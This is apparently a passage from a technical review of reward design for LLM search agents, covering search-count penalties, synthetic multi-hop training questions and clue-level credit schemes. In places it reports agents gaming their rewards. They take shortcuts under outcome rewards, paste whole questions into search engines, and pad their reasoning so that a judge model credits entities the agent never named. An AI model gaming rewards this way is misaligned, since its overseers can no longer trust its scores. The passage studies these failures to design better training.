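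*Search Wisely* (2025) defines over-search as searching for something the model could have worked out from its own knowledge and earlier steps, and under-search as a step without a search that produces a wrong result. For example, an agent over-searches if it looks up Britney Spears's birthplace when it already knows it, and under-searches if it wrongly guesses Houston without searching. Under-search also includes reasoning mistakes that no search would have fixed.

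Outcome rewards can cause over-search too. When Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, rewarded only the answer, attempts without a search had almost disappeared by training step 50. The share of searches made after the agent already had enough evidence rose to about half. (Han and colleagues' small models went the other way, into retrieval collapse.)

### Four ways to limit searching

The table compares four rules on the same attempts. A correct answer earns 1 before any adjustment, and each correct attempt needed only one of its searches.

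| Rule | Correct, 1 call | Correct, 4 calls | Wrong, no calls | Wrong, 4 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap of 4 calls | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of 0.05 per call | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Bonus of 0.05 per unused call, correct answers only | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus of 0.4 times the share of searches that were needed, correct answers only | 1.40 | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |

A hard cap limits the number of search calls, but it gives the agent no reason to use fewer than the cap allows, and it cuts off questions that need more. The penalty for each call and the bonus for unused calls both favour fewer calls, whether or not the extra ones are useful. Only the last rule depends on whether the calls were needed, so it would give the second attempt 1.40 as well if all four searches had been necessary.

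If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, another search raises the expected reward only when it increases the chance of answering correctly by more than the penalty per call. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 and an agent has a 0.50 chance of answering correctly if it stops now. If another search raises the chance to 0.58, the expected reward is $0.58 - 0.05 = 0.53$, so the agent should search. If it raises the chance only to 0.53, the expected reward is 0.48, and the agent should stop.

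The rule has to apply to whole plans, because a search for the perfume may not help until the agent also looks up the singer. If the two searches together raise the chance from 0.10 to 0.70, the gain of 0.60 far exceeds their combined penalty of 0.10.

Under the bonus for unused calls, a smaller gain in accuracy justifies a search, because the agent loses the bonus for that call only when it answers correctly. With no searches, the expected reward is $0.50 \times 1.20 = 0.60$. One search that raises the chance of a correct answer to 0.53 gives $0.53 \times 1.15 \approx 0.61$, so searching now gives a slightly higher expected reward.

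Penalties per call can also outweigh the reward for a correct answer in long searches. Dou and colleagues' agents averaged 47.7 calls, which would incur a penalty of about 2.4 at this rate, so a correct answer would score far below a wrong answer with no searches. *CARE-PO* (2026) avoids this by multiplying the value of the result by an efficiency factor, so that every failed attempt scores below every successful one. It also measures calls against a budget estimated for each task before training, so one call uses a third of a budget of 3 but a tenth of a budget of 10.

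### Why a tiny penalty can dominate

As with a small partial reward, making the cost small does not make it harmless under GRPO. Suppose four attempts at an easy question are all correct and use 1, 2, 3 and 4 calls. With a cost of $c$ per call, their mean reward is $1 - 2.5c$ and the sample standard deviation is about $1.29c$. The advantages are

$$\frac{1.5c}{1.29c} \approx 1.16, \quad 0.39, \quad -0.39, \quad -1.16.$$

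The size of the penalty cancels out, so 0.001 per call has the same effect as 0.05. Without the penalty, all four advantages would be 0. On easy questions, the model therefore learns only from the number of calls, and training favours the shortest attempt even if its answer was a guess that the other three attempts checked.

The penalty has much less effect in groups that mix correct and wrong answers. If three attempts answer correctly with two calls each and one answers wrongly with none, the advantages are 0.5 for each correct attempt and −1.5 for the wrong one, with or without the penalty. But as the agent improves, more groups contain only correct answers, and the penalty's influence grows.

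A plain penalty per call also causes a problem when every attempt fails. Four wrong answers after 1, 2, 3 and 4 calls get the same four advantages as above, so the agent learns to stop searching sooner on the hardest questions. Applying the penalty only to correct answers fixes this, but not the problem with easy questions. *AdaTIR* (2026) penalizes only correct answers and also adjusts the penalty for difficulty, estimated from the group's success rate. In an all-correct group, standard GRPO would cancel that adjustment too, because it is the same for every attempt.

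Tang and colleagues tried a fixed penalty on search calls. The number of searches fell sharply, accuracy was lower than with the outcome reward alone, and training collapsed around step 250. This fits the calculation, but GRPO's standardisation can't be the only cause of such failures. PPO does not compare attempts within a group, yet in the tool-use experiments of *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026), it often cut calls even faster than GRPO, and its accuracy was more volatile.

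### Judging each search

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, check each decision instead of counting calls. The agent has to write its reasoning as separate steps, each with or without a search, and a program checks them as follows:

1. For a step with a search, the model in training gets the query as a standalone question and answers it from memory. If a judge model finds that this answer means the same as the step's conclusion, the step counts as over-search.
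2. For a step without a search, another model checks the facts and the logic. If either is wrong, the step counts as under-search.

Let $y$ be 1 for a correct answer, $f$ be 1 for a valid format, and $g$ be the number of good steps among $n$. The reward is

$$R = 0.8y + 0.2f + 0.4\,y f\,\frac{g}{n}.$$

The agent searched for the perfume, then for Spears's birthplace, and then once more to check the town. If it already knew the birthplace, only the first search was good, and the reward is $1 + 0.4/3 \approx 1.13$. Stating the birthplace from memory after the first search would earn 1.4. The rule therefore lowers the reward for checking a remembered fact, which is reasonable only if the model's memory is reliable.

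The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, counting an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer. The over-search rate is calculated as a share of the steps with a search, and the under-search rate as a share of the steps without one.

| Bonus for good steps | Accuracy (%) | Over-search (%) | Under-search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
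| Over-search check only | 58.8 | 4.9 | 52.7 |
| Under-search check only | 63.3 | 6.6 | 16.9 |
| Both checks | 64.1 | 4.9 | 38.1 |

Nearly all of the gain in accuracy comes from catching under-search. Penalising over-search alone made the agent reluctant to search and slightly less accurate. (The over-search rates in the second and fourth rows are identical on all seven question sets, to the decimal, which suggests a copying error in one of them.)

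With both checks, the agent averaged 1.75 searches per question, compared with 2.45 for Search-R1. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO improved from 61.2% to 67.2%, and its over-search rate fell from 5.2% to 2.3%. Wu and colleagues emphasize a fall from over 27%, but that starting figure comes from earlier work that used a different test for over-search.

In a manual review of 200 trajectories, the over-search check was right 98.3% of the time and the under-search check 95.6%. The checks took about 13% of the time in each training step. Replacing the judges with 4-billion-parameter models lowered the trained agent's accuracy only to 63.4%. Raising the bonus weight from 0.4 to 0.6 had a larger effect, reducing accuracy to 62.5%. Wu and colleagues attribute this drop to short, cautious plans that leave out corrective steps.

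### Estimating what the agent already knows

Tang and colleagues' own method, SAAS, tests whether the agent needs to search for a question at all. What it knows changes during training, and in their preliminary run the share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. For each question, the model makes four attempts with the search engine and four without it. The results determine the penalty:

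- If at least two of the attempts without search are correct, every search costs 0.05.
- If none of them is correct but an attempt with search is, only searches beyond the fewest used by any correct attempt cost 0.05.
- In all other cases, searches are free.

Only fully correct answers are penalised. Training also has two stages, with no penalty until the score on validation questions stops improving.

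The first two penalties have almost the same effect under GRPO because they differ by a constant for correct attempts in the same group. If all four attempts with search are correct and use 1, 2, 3 and 4 calls, both penalties produce advantages of 1.16, 0.39, −0.39 and −1.16. The estimate therefore matters mainly for the questions it exempts, which are those that exactly one of the four attempts without search got right.

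The staging may contribute more to accuracy. Removing it lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 45.8% to 40.9%. Keeping the staging but estimating the model's knowledge only once, before training, gave an accuracy of 42.8%.

The next table compares SAAS with GRPO rewarded only on the answer's F1. Results are averaged over seven question sets, and a judge model marked the answers. "Unneeded" is the share of questions answerable from memory for which the agent searched anyway, and "redundant" is the share of searches that gave the model no new information.

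| Model | Training | Accuracy (%) | Searches | Unneeded (%) | Redundant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Answer only | 46.5 | 2.26 | 100.0 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | SAAS | 45.8 | 1.13 | 60.6 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Answer only | 50.2 | 2.94 | 100.0 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | SAAS | 48.7 | 0.97 | 45.9 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Answer only | 53.6 | 2.21 | 100.0 | 13.3 |
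| Qwen3, 4 billion | SAAS | 52.8 | 1.25 | 47.5 | 6.1 |

SAAS removes between 43% and 67% of searches and lowers average accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points, but the loss varies by dataset. For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at about 74% while average searches fell from 2.26 to 0.56. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, searches fell from 3.86 to 1.18 and accuracy fell from 49.2% to 45.9%. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell by 4.0 points. Tang and colleagues measured over-search but not under-search, and these losses suggest that the agent now stops searching too early on some multi-hop questions.

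### Adapting the depth of search

*AutoSearch* (Sun, Chong and colleagues, 2026) first made untrained models search a fixed number of times. A 14-billion-parameter model needed one search to come close to its best score on Natural Questions, but three on Bamboogle. Its Bamboogle score fell with a fourth search. The best number of searches also depended on the model. On Bamboogle, a 7-billion-parameter model peaked at two searches, while a 3-billion-parameter model was still improving at the maximum number of searches.

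In training, the agent therefore writes a provisional answer after every search. The sufficient depth, $t_c$, is the number of searches the agent has made when this answer first matches the reference. Each search up to that point earns about $0.4/t_c - 0.05$, and each later one loses 0.1. If no provisional answer is ever correct, each search earns 0.025, which encourages the agent to keep searching.

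The agent earns $0.4 - 0.05\,t_c$ in total for searches up to the sufficient depth. An agent that needs two searches and stops there gets 0.30, while one that makes two more gets 0.10. The agent also earns a quality reward for any rise in the provisional answer's F1 above its previous best, and separate rewards for the final answer and format.

Removing the efficiency reward from a 3-billion-parameter model raised the average number of searches from 1.36 to 3.28 and lowered exact match from 44.3% to 43.3%. This is good evidence that most of the extra searches were useless. But the efficiency reward needs to be combined with the quality reward. Without the quality reward, the agent searched less, and F1 on HotpotQA fell from 50.5 to 43.2.

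The 7-billion-parameter version scored 48.0% with an average of 1.27 searches, compared with 46.8% and 2.36 for Search-R1. On HotpotQA, the agent could have answered 5.8% of questions before its last search, compared with 32.4% for Search-R1. The number of searches increased only modestly, from about 1.05 on single-hop datasets to between 1.3 and 1.6 on multi-hop ones.

Error rates from these studies are not comparable, because each defines over-search differently. Wu and colleagues report redundant-search rates of 2.3% and 6.2% for their 7-billion-parameter agents. Tang and colleagues, using a similar definition, measured 19.5% for the HiPRAG agent they tested, and found that it searched on every question it could have answered from memory. Accuracy scores are not comparable either. The 7-billion-parameter HiPRAG agent scored 49.8% with Tang and colleagues' judge, slightly above SAAS, but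 only 35.9% on exact match in Sun and colleagues' tests. HiPRAG rewards any answer that contains the reference, so its training does not favor the short answers that exact match requires.

### Rewarding more searches

*ReZero* (Dao and Le, 2025) instead rewards every search after the first, provided that the agent finishes with an answer. The answer does not have to be correct, so among attempts that end in a wrong answer, the one with the most searches scores highest, all else being equal. Dao and Le trained a 3-billion-parameter model on documents about the Apollo 3 mission and tested it on 32 held-out passages. The best accuracy during training was 46.88% with this reward and 25.00% without it.

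The model trained with the retry reward answered 15 questions correctly at its best, compared with 8 for the model trained without it. Each version was trained only once, and the best point in training was chosen using the test questions. Accuracy later fell to 0% for both models, by step 450 with the retry reward and by step 700 without it. The result is weak evidence that retry rewards help early in training, and it doesn't show that the benefit lasts.

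*Pangu DeepDiver* (Shi, Tan and colleagues, 2025) rewards searching only where it made a difference. If at least one attempt with a search solves a question and no attempt without one does, each successful attempt earns an extra 1.0. Because every successful attempt in such a group used search, the bonus doubles all the rewards for correct answers, and GRPO's standardisation cancels the doubling. The bonus can matter only in relation to other parts of the reward, such as the one for format.

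Shi and colleagues' agent learned to search more, probably because they trained it on the live web with questions a model is unlikely to have memorised, such as the price of a Halloween night ticket at a Shenzhen theme park. On their test set, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 27.9% with 1.85 rounds of searching after imitating a larger model, and 37.6% with 2.51 rounds after reinforcement learning. Part of this gain came from stricter grading late in training, which raised the score from 29.1% to 37.6%. Continuing with lenient grading brought almost no improvement.

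The extra searching helped mainly on difficult questions. On the harder part of the test, the trained agent scored 27.9% with 2.60 search rounds, while DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model using the same search process, scored 24.2% with 1.58. On the easier part, the trained agent scored lower than DeepSeek-R1 (55.6% against 61.1%) despite using more rounds (2.34 against 1.30). DeepSeek-R1 has more knowledge before it searches, which helps most on the easier questions.

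Rewards for more searching therefore suit obscure or recent facts, multi-hop questions, and agents that have not yet learned to use the search engine. Penalties suit questions about single facts that the model can often answer without searching, once it can search competently. The order in which rewards are applied seems to matter for other tools as well. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model using image tools made about one call per question when only accuracy was rewarded. Rewarding every call led to many redundant ones, and rewarding only calls tied to the answer made the model too cautious. After a first stage that combined both rewards, the model kept making three to five calls per question in a second stage with no bonus for using tools.

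## Hard synthetic questions with short answers

An agent can learn long searches from a reward only if the training questions require them. Tao, Peng and colleagues point out in *TRACE* (2026) that once an agent has learned to write one or two good queries, it gains little from practising on more two-hop questions like those in HotpotQA. Developers have therefore turned to questions that take many searches to answer but are easy to check. Each answer is a single name, number or date, which a program or a judge model can compare with the reference answer almost instantly.

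BrowseComp, the source of the questions in BrowseComp-Plus, is the best-known test of this kind. One question asks for a humorous fictional character who sometimes addresses the audience, once received help from ascetics, and had a television show with fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and the 1980s. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote the questions and checked that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could not solve them.

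*DeepDive* (Lu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) lists early scores of 1.9% for GPT-4o with browsing and 51.5% for Deep Research. Steel.dev's leaderboard now shows 92.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, though another table it cites gives the same model 90.4%. In August 2026, OpenRouter measured 89.0% for Claude Opus 5 in its own test, with a 95% range of 86.2% to 91.3%. The software around a model also affects its score. The 35-billion-parameter agent trained in *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) scored 45.5% with one way of managing its accumulated search history and 64.6% with another.

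### Building a question

The perfume example can become a question of this kind in six steps:

1. Walk through linked pages. The article on Curious leads to the one on Britney Spears, which leads to McComb. The last page, McComb, is the answer.
2. Write the direct question: "In which town was the singer behind the perfume Curious born?"
3. Blur the names and dates. "The perfume Curious" becomes "a perfume from the mid-2000s", so the agent can't search for it by name.
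4. Check that only one answer fits. Several singers had perfumes in those years, so the question now needs another clue, such as that Bo Diddley came from the same town.
5. Remove shortcuts. With Bo Diddley's name in the question, an agent could look up his birthplace and ignore the perfume. The clue should mention only a rock and roll musician born in the late 1920s.
6. Confirm that the sources support the answer. A second model gets the question and the pages, but not the answer, and has to arrive at McComb.

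Steps 3 and 4 conflict because removing a detail makes the question harder to search for but also makes it more likely that a second answer fits.

### Three pipelines

Lu and colleagues take their paths from two public knowledge graphs. Each path has five to nine steps and passes only through entities with four to eight outgoing links, because very popular entities make answers predictable and isolated ones don't let the path continue. A language model chooses each next entity to keep the path coherent. The answer is an attribute of the last entity, and another model makes the details along the path vaguer, for example by turning dates into ranges. GPT-4o with basic search then tries each question four times, and the pipeline discards the question if any attempt succeeds. This produced 3,250 questions.

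The filter can't distinguish a hard question from a broken one. Suppose 5 of 100 draft questions have a wrong reference answer, and the filter keeps all 5 but removes 80% of the other 95. Broken questions are then 5 of the remaining 24, so their share rises from 5% to 21%.

Tao and colleagues start from a document in a fixed collection and retrieve others related to it. A language model writes a question that connects them, using one of five templates. For example, the question may ask which single entity meets conditions from different documents, or how many items do. The model must make at least one detail vague. A verifier rejects the question if one source is enough to answer it, if a simple query finds the answer, or if one of the cited documents is unnecessary. The model then gets the reason and tries again. Finally, a separate model call derives an answer from only the question and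 the source documents, and the pipeline drops the question if this answer doesn't match the original.

That last check shows that the answer follows from the chosen documents, but not that it is unique, because a document outside the set could support a different answer.

In *SearchArt* (2026), by Huawei Cloud's Post-Training Team, an agent builds the graph itself by searching the web, starting from obscure entities that a model is unlikely to have memorised. The pipeline then samples parts of the graph, favouring those with long chains, many branches and evidence spread over many sources. A language model writes a question from each part and can lengthen it only if the answer stays unique.

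The printed measure of spread seems to be inverted. It divides the standard deviation of the number of facts per source by the mean, so it rises as the evidence becomes more concentrated. Six facts from six pages give 0, while five facts from one page and one from another give 2/3. Unless the actual program ranks low values first, questions that one page largely answers would rank higher.

The three pipelines also differ in what a question has to pass:

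| Pipeline | Attempts that must fail | Attempts that must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDive | Four by GPT-4o with basic search | None |
| TRACE | None, but a verifier rejects questions it considers easy | One derivation from the source documents |
| SearchArt | Every attempt by a baseline model without search | At least one by a strong agent with search |

SearchArt's combination is the best protection against broken questions, because a strong agent has to find the reference answer at least once. But it still keeps an ambiguous question if one attempt matches the reference and all the others agree on a different, equally valid answer.

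### Do the questions demand long searches?

The case for this kind of training holds only if the questions require long searches, the answer check is reliable, and the skill carries over to reports.

To test the effect of the questions, Lu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on either HotpotQA or their own synthetic set. They made this comparison once with imitation of recorded searches and once with reinforcement learning, starting both reinforcement learning runs from the same imitation-trained model. BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese-language counterpart of BrowseComp.

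| Training stage | Questions | BrowseComp sample (%) | Tool calls | BrowseComp-ZH (%) | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | HotpotQA | 4.9 | 20.2 | 13.5 | 11.1 |
| Imitation | Synthetic | 7.5 | 32.7 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | HotpotQA | 9.2 | 33.2 | 22.7 | 23.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | Synthetic | 12.0 | 36.3 | 29.7 | 24.9 |

Training on the synthetic questions gave better results in every comparison. The 2.8-point gap on BrowseComp after reinforcement learning amounts to only about seven questions, because the sample has 266. The 7.0-point gap on BrowseComp-ZH is more convincing. Most of the difference in search length came from imitation learning.

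A model can also learn from such questions without any recorded searches. Tao and colleagues raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on BrowseComp-Plus from 7.2% to 30.0% by rewarding only the final answer. When they also rewarded each tool call for how much more likely it made the right answer, as in *IG-Search*, the score rose to 35.6%. On BrowseComp itself, where the agent had to search the open web, the answer reward alone raised the score much less, from 3.3% to 5.1%.

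The main objection to this premise is that a question that seems to need many steps can have a short solution. An agent might guess that the rock and roll musician is Bo Diddley, look up his birthplace and get the full reward for answering "McComb", without considering the part of the question about perfume. *Chaining the Evidence* found the same tendency in an agent trained on outcome reward alone.

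Some questions with shortcuts also pass the filters. One of the TRACE training questions asks for a maker of everyday-carry gear and describes its Friday evening "drops", its stitching, a similar product from another company and a hand-dyed item from an Atlanta shop. In one successful attempt, the agent pasted the entire question into the search engine, and an excerpt in the results showed the answer, Godspeed Tactical, before the agent had opened a page. In two of the five successful attempts that Tao and colleagues describe, searching for the question's text was the most useful step. They chose these examples as illustrations, so it is unknown how often this happens overall.

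A longer search isn't necessarily better, either. When Lu and colleagues sampled several attempts per question, choosing the most common answer gave 18.8% accuracy on the BrowseComp sample, while choosing the answer from the attempt with the fewest tool calls gave 24.8%. They suggest that the agent stops early when it has found a good answer and keeps searching when it is unsure. They also report that training on difficult questions led their agent to search more than it needed to.

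### Is the answer check reliable?

Comparing two short answers is much easier than grading a report, but the comparison is only reliable if the reference answer is correct. Chen and colleagues found errors even in BrowseComp, whose questions people wrote by hand. One question asks for a book whose author later returned to acting, but the author and the actor are two people with the same name. Another asks for the username of a person who wrote a story on an internet forum, and the reference gives only one of three credited usernames. Chen and colleagues removed 13 questions because they had ambiguous or multiple answers. Errors in the benchmark may therefore account for some of the answers from today's best models that are still marked wrong.

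If a question has a second valid answer, training can penalize correct searches. Suppose one of five attempts gives the reference answer and the other four give another answer that fits every clue. Under GRPO, the first attempt has an advantage of 2 and the others each have $-0.5$, so training makes the model less likely to repeat those four searches.

The check can also reward a lucky guess. Another TRACE question describes two Canadian airlines and asks which of them won recognition as an employer. An agent that has identified both can guess and be right half the time.

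Names with several spellings or translations also cause errors, because a string comparison can't handle them all. *SearchArt* applies fixed rules first and uses a judge model when the rules are inconclusive. The Huawei team also built a separate auditor to look for wrong judgments and reward hacking, and after each experiment they add any new tricks they find to its instructions. They apparently did not trust the judge alone, even for short answers.

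### Does the skill carry over to reports?

Finding an obscure fact takes some of the skills needed for a report, such as writing queries, following leads and recognising a useful page. But a report also requires deciding which facts matter, weighing sources that disagree and organising the material. A reward for a short answer doesn't depend on how well the agent organises material, and it depends on the other two skills only as far as they affect the answer. Xie and colleagues therefore argue that training on single-answer questions does not generalise to the full range of research tasks.

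A second experiment in *DeepDive* gives this view limited support. Annotators working with OpenAI's o3 model wrote about 3,300 harder questions, and training on them instead of the graph questions raised accuracy on BrowseComp, which tests fact-finding, from 15.3% to 22.2%. But accuracy fell from 25.5% to 23.0% on SEAL-0, a test that Lu and colleagues say depends on choosing among different search results.

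*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) compares agents on four long-answer benchmarks covering science, health and general topics. Its agent, DR Tulu-8B, first learned to imitate recorded searches for both short answers and reports, then trained on reports alone with rubric scores as the main reward. The table's last column excludes ScholarQA, the science benchmark that weights citations heavily.

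| Model | Main training | Average of four benchmarks | Average without ScholarQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1-7B | Short answers | 14.9 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B with DR Tulu's search tools | No search training | 31.9 | 23.5 |
| WebExplorer-8B | Short answers | 44.4 | 45.1 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, 30 billion parameters | Short answers | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| DR Tulu-8B | Imitation of both, then reports | 65.6 | 58.0 |

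The table may understate how well short-answer training transfers. The agents trained on short answers had not learned to write reports and produced no citations, so their citation scores on ScholarQA were zero. Without that benchmark, DR Tulu's lead over Tongyi DeepResearch shrinks from 15.6 points to 6.8. WebExplorer-8B also did much better than the untrained model of the same size, which suggests that some of the skill carried over. Search-R1's very low score may be due more to its easy training questions and its habit of giving brief answers than to short-answer training in general.

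The writing process also affected scores in the same comparison. WebThinker, a 32-billion-parameter agent, averaged 28.9 in its ordinary mode and 50.2 when it followed a fixed procedure for writing reports. The model could evidently find much of the material but didn't turn it into a report without that procedure.

In a more controlled test, Shao and colleagues also varied the recorded searches used for imitation. Dropping the report examples substantially lowered scores on every report benchmark. Dropping the short-answer examples lowered short-answer performance but left report scores largely unchanged. Imitating short-answer searches is therefore not enough to teach report writing, although the experiment doesn't test reinforcement learning on short answers. Training on 5% of the full mixture, or about 800 examples, brought large gains on reports, probably in part because a model can learn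 the format quickly.

*QUEST* provides a closer comparison of complete agents because Xie and colleagues trained a version from the same 30-billion-parameter base model as Tongyi DeepResearch. They trained it on both factual tasks and open-ended reports, and scored both with rubrics. Tongyi DeepResearch, trained on single-answer questions, scored higher on BrowseComp (43.4% against 37.0%), but QUEST scored higher on both report benchmarks (45.3 against 40.5, and 74.1 against 56.3). QUEST also scored higher on BrowseComp-Plus, so Tongyi DeepResearch wasn't better on every factual benchmark.

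This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of question type. QUEST was trained on searches recorded from Tongyi DeepResearch, with final reports polished by GPT-5.2, and it also managed its history differently. Still, an agent trained on single-answer questions could produce searches good enough to train a better report writer, once another model had improved the writing. This fits the view that search skills carry over to report writing better than synthesis skills do.

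A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model, one on short answers and the other on reports, with the same tools, amount of computation and few examples of report format. The Huawei team instead trained one agent on both kinds of task. To create report tasks, *SearchArt* takes a published survey and has a language model infer the question that the survey would answer well, without revealing the survey's title or authors. The 27-billion-parameter agent scored 70.06% on BrowseComp and 52.55 on DeepResearch Bench, a report benchmark, but these scores don't show what each kind of task contributed.

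### From reports back to short answers

Training on reports can also improve short answers. DR Tulu's reinforcement learning used only long-form questions, yet its average on three short-answer tests rose from 58.0 to 61.3. Almost three-quarters of the gain came from WebWalkerQA, where accuracy rose from 31.9% to 39.0%. On SimpleQA, a test of single facts, accuracy rose only from 75.5% to 75.9%. The model had already seen short-answer questions during imitation training, so the result shows only that report training can improve an existing skill.

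The effect doesn't occur everywhere. In *QUEST*, reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks substantially improved reports but slightly lowered scores on GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam, which both have short answers. Xie and colleagues suspect that rewarding readable, well-sourced reports weakened the expert reasoning these tests require. Their smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, did well on both tests after imitation learning alone but remained far behind the larger models on reports.

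## Credit for each clue confirmed on the way to the answer

In a synthetic question built from linked facts, each clue describes an entity that the question leaves unnamed. An agent that works through the whole perfume question should be able to name the perfume, the singer and the musician as well as the town, and a training program can give partial credit for each one. Unlike evidence coverage, this doesn't require a list of gold documents, because the agent can confirm a clue on any page.

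### Naming the hidden entities

The simplest check looks for names. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision*, kept the list of entities behind each synthetic question, which developers usually throw away. Their method, E-GRPO, counts how many of these names appear word for word in the agent's written reasoning. If $m_i$ is the share of names in attempt $i$, and $m_{\max}$ the highest share in its group, the reward is

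$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct,} \\ 0.3\, m_i / m_{\max} & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

Attempts that have format errors or exceed the length limit get 0. An attempt that names two of three entities but gives a wrong answer gets 0.2 if the best attempt in the group named all three.

Naming entities correlates with success, as correct attempts named more of them than failed ones on 1,939 questions and fewer on 487. But an agent can name an entity in its reasoning without establishing anything about it. One question asks for a naval officer who led a polar expedition on a ship named after an Austrian admiral, later proposed an international research programme, and won a British geographical society's medal. The answer is Karl Weyprecht. A failed attempt settled on his co-leader, Julius von Payer. E-GRPO would still credit it for naming two of the three listed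 entities, the ship Tegetthoff and the society's Founder's Medal, even though it mentioned the medal only as an example of an honour to look for.

Zhao and colleagues used this crude check because two alternatives gave undeserved credit. When they tried a judge model, the agent padded its reasoning with plausible phrases that led the judge to credit entities the agent hadn't named. Looking for the names in retrieved text gave credit for entities that the agent had been shown but never used.

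On BrowseComp, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 9.3% with E-GRPO and 6.3% with the outcome reward, but a 30-billion-parameter model gained less, scoring 12.9% rather than 12.3%. In *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used almost the same rule, and an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over seven question sets rose only from 55.2% to 56.1%. The rank correlation between the share of names and a correct answer was only 0.16, and they caution that some of this correlation may reflect longer attempts.

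Confirming how entities are related seems to matter more than finding them. *STAMP* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) sorted attempts by what their cited pages confirmed. Accuracy was 18.0% for attempts that confirmed none of the hidden facts, 30.8% for those that confirmed only entities, and 69.1% for those that confirmed a relation between them.

### Checking each clue against cited pages

The citation-aware rubric reward, or CaRR, which *Chaining the Evidence* introduced in January 2026, checks relations as well as names. It works as follows:

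1. Before training, a language model splits the question into single-fact statements, with placeholders for the hidden entities.
2. A judge model reads the agent's final response and records the name it gives for each entity. A statement stays in the running only if the response names all of its entities.
3. The judge fills in the names and checks whether the pages cited in the response support the statement. It sees only text from those pages that the agent actually retrieved.
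4. A program starts at the final answer and moves between supported statements that share an entity. It drops any statement it can't reach.

The reward is the number of remaining statements divided by the number in the question.

Suppose a simplified perfume question asks for the town where a rock and roll musician and a singer with a mid-2000s perfume were both born. The agent answers "McComb", names both people, and cites several pages, but none of those pages links the singer to the perfume, Curious.

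| Statement with the agent's names filled in | Supported by a cited page | Linked to McComb | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious is a perfume from the mid-2000s | Yes | No | No |
| Curious is Britney Spears's perfume | No | Not checked | No |
| Britney Spears was born in McComb | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The rock and roll musician Bo Diddley was born in McComb | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two of the four statements count, so the reward is 0.5. The launch date is true and has a source, but it doesn't count because the link between it and the answer is missing. Without this last check, an agent could name any perfume from those years, cite a page about it and get credit.

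CaRR also guards against agents that cite dozens of pages in case some support their statements, by having the program use at most 20 cited pages.

The names don't have to match the ones used to write the question. If another singer from McComb also had a perfume in the mid-2000s, she would count. Accepting any match makes sense because a deliberately vague clue can fit more than one entity, and it avoids the problem of incomplete labels. It also means CaRR needs only the question and its answer, whereas E-GRPO needs the list of hidden entities.

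In a manual review of 10 trajectories, the judge assessed 97.7% of the names and 95.1% of the statements correctly. At that accuracy on statements, with ten statements per question and independent errors, the judge would still get at least one statement wrong in about 40% of trajectories.

### Why wrong answers earn nothing

The training method, C-GRPO, combines this score with the outcome reward. If $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\hat c$ is the attempt's CaRR score divided by the highest in its group, then

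$$R = 0.7\,a + 0.3\,a\,\hat c.$$

A correct answer with half as many confirmed statements as the best attempt earns 0.85. A wrong answer earns 0, however many clues the agent confirmed.

This rule discourages the shortcuts that an outcome reward allows. Suppose all five attempts at a question are correct, but one confirms every statement and the other four confirm half. The thorough attempt gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0.85 each, so GRPO gives the thorough attempt an advantage of 2 and each of the others $-0.5$. With the outcome reward alone, all five advantages would be 0.

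Suppose wrong answers could also earn the 0.3. In a group of eight, one attempt answers correctly with full clue credit, one answers wrongly with full clue credit, and six run out of space. The rewards are 1, 0.3 and six zeros, giving the wrong attempt an advantage of $+0.41$. Training would then encourage its wrong answer along with its searches. Under C-GRPO, the wrong attempt's advantage is $-0.38$.

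*Chaining the Evidence* reports that groups like this are common early in training, when few attempts succeed and many run too long. When the researchers gave clue credit to every attempt, a 4-billion-parameter model's BrowseComp score fell from 17.5% to 13.3%, below the 14.1% it had scored before any reinforcement learning. The model also scored below its starting point on the other three benchmarks. The drawback of C-GRPO's rule is that the model learns nothing from a group with no correct answer, even if some attempts came close.

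### Fewer shortcuts

The table gives BrowseComp accuracy for the 30-billion-parameter model. The context limit is how much text, in tokens, the agent can work with in one attempt. Reinforcement learning used the 64,000-token limit.

| Training | 64,000 tokens (%) | 128,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded searches only | 12.2 | 20.5 |
| Then outcome reward | 16.0 | 18.9 |
| Then E-GRPO | 13.1 | 18.5 |
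| Then C-GRPO | 17.9 | 24.8 |

The outcome reward improved results at the limit used in training but worsened them at higher limits. Agents trained with it made fewer and fewer tool calls as training went on, while agents trained with C-GRPO made more after an initial drop. This fits the paper's explanation that the outcome reward taught agents shortcuts, which work well under a tight limit but fail on questions that need careful checking.

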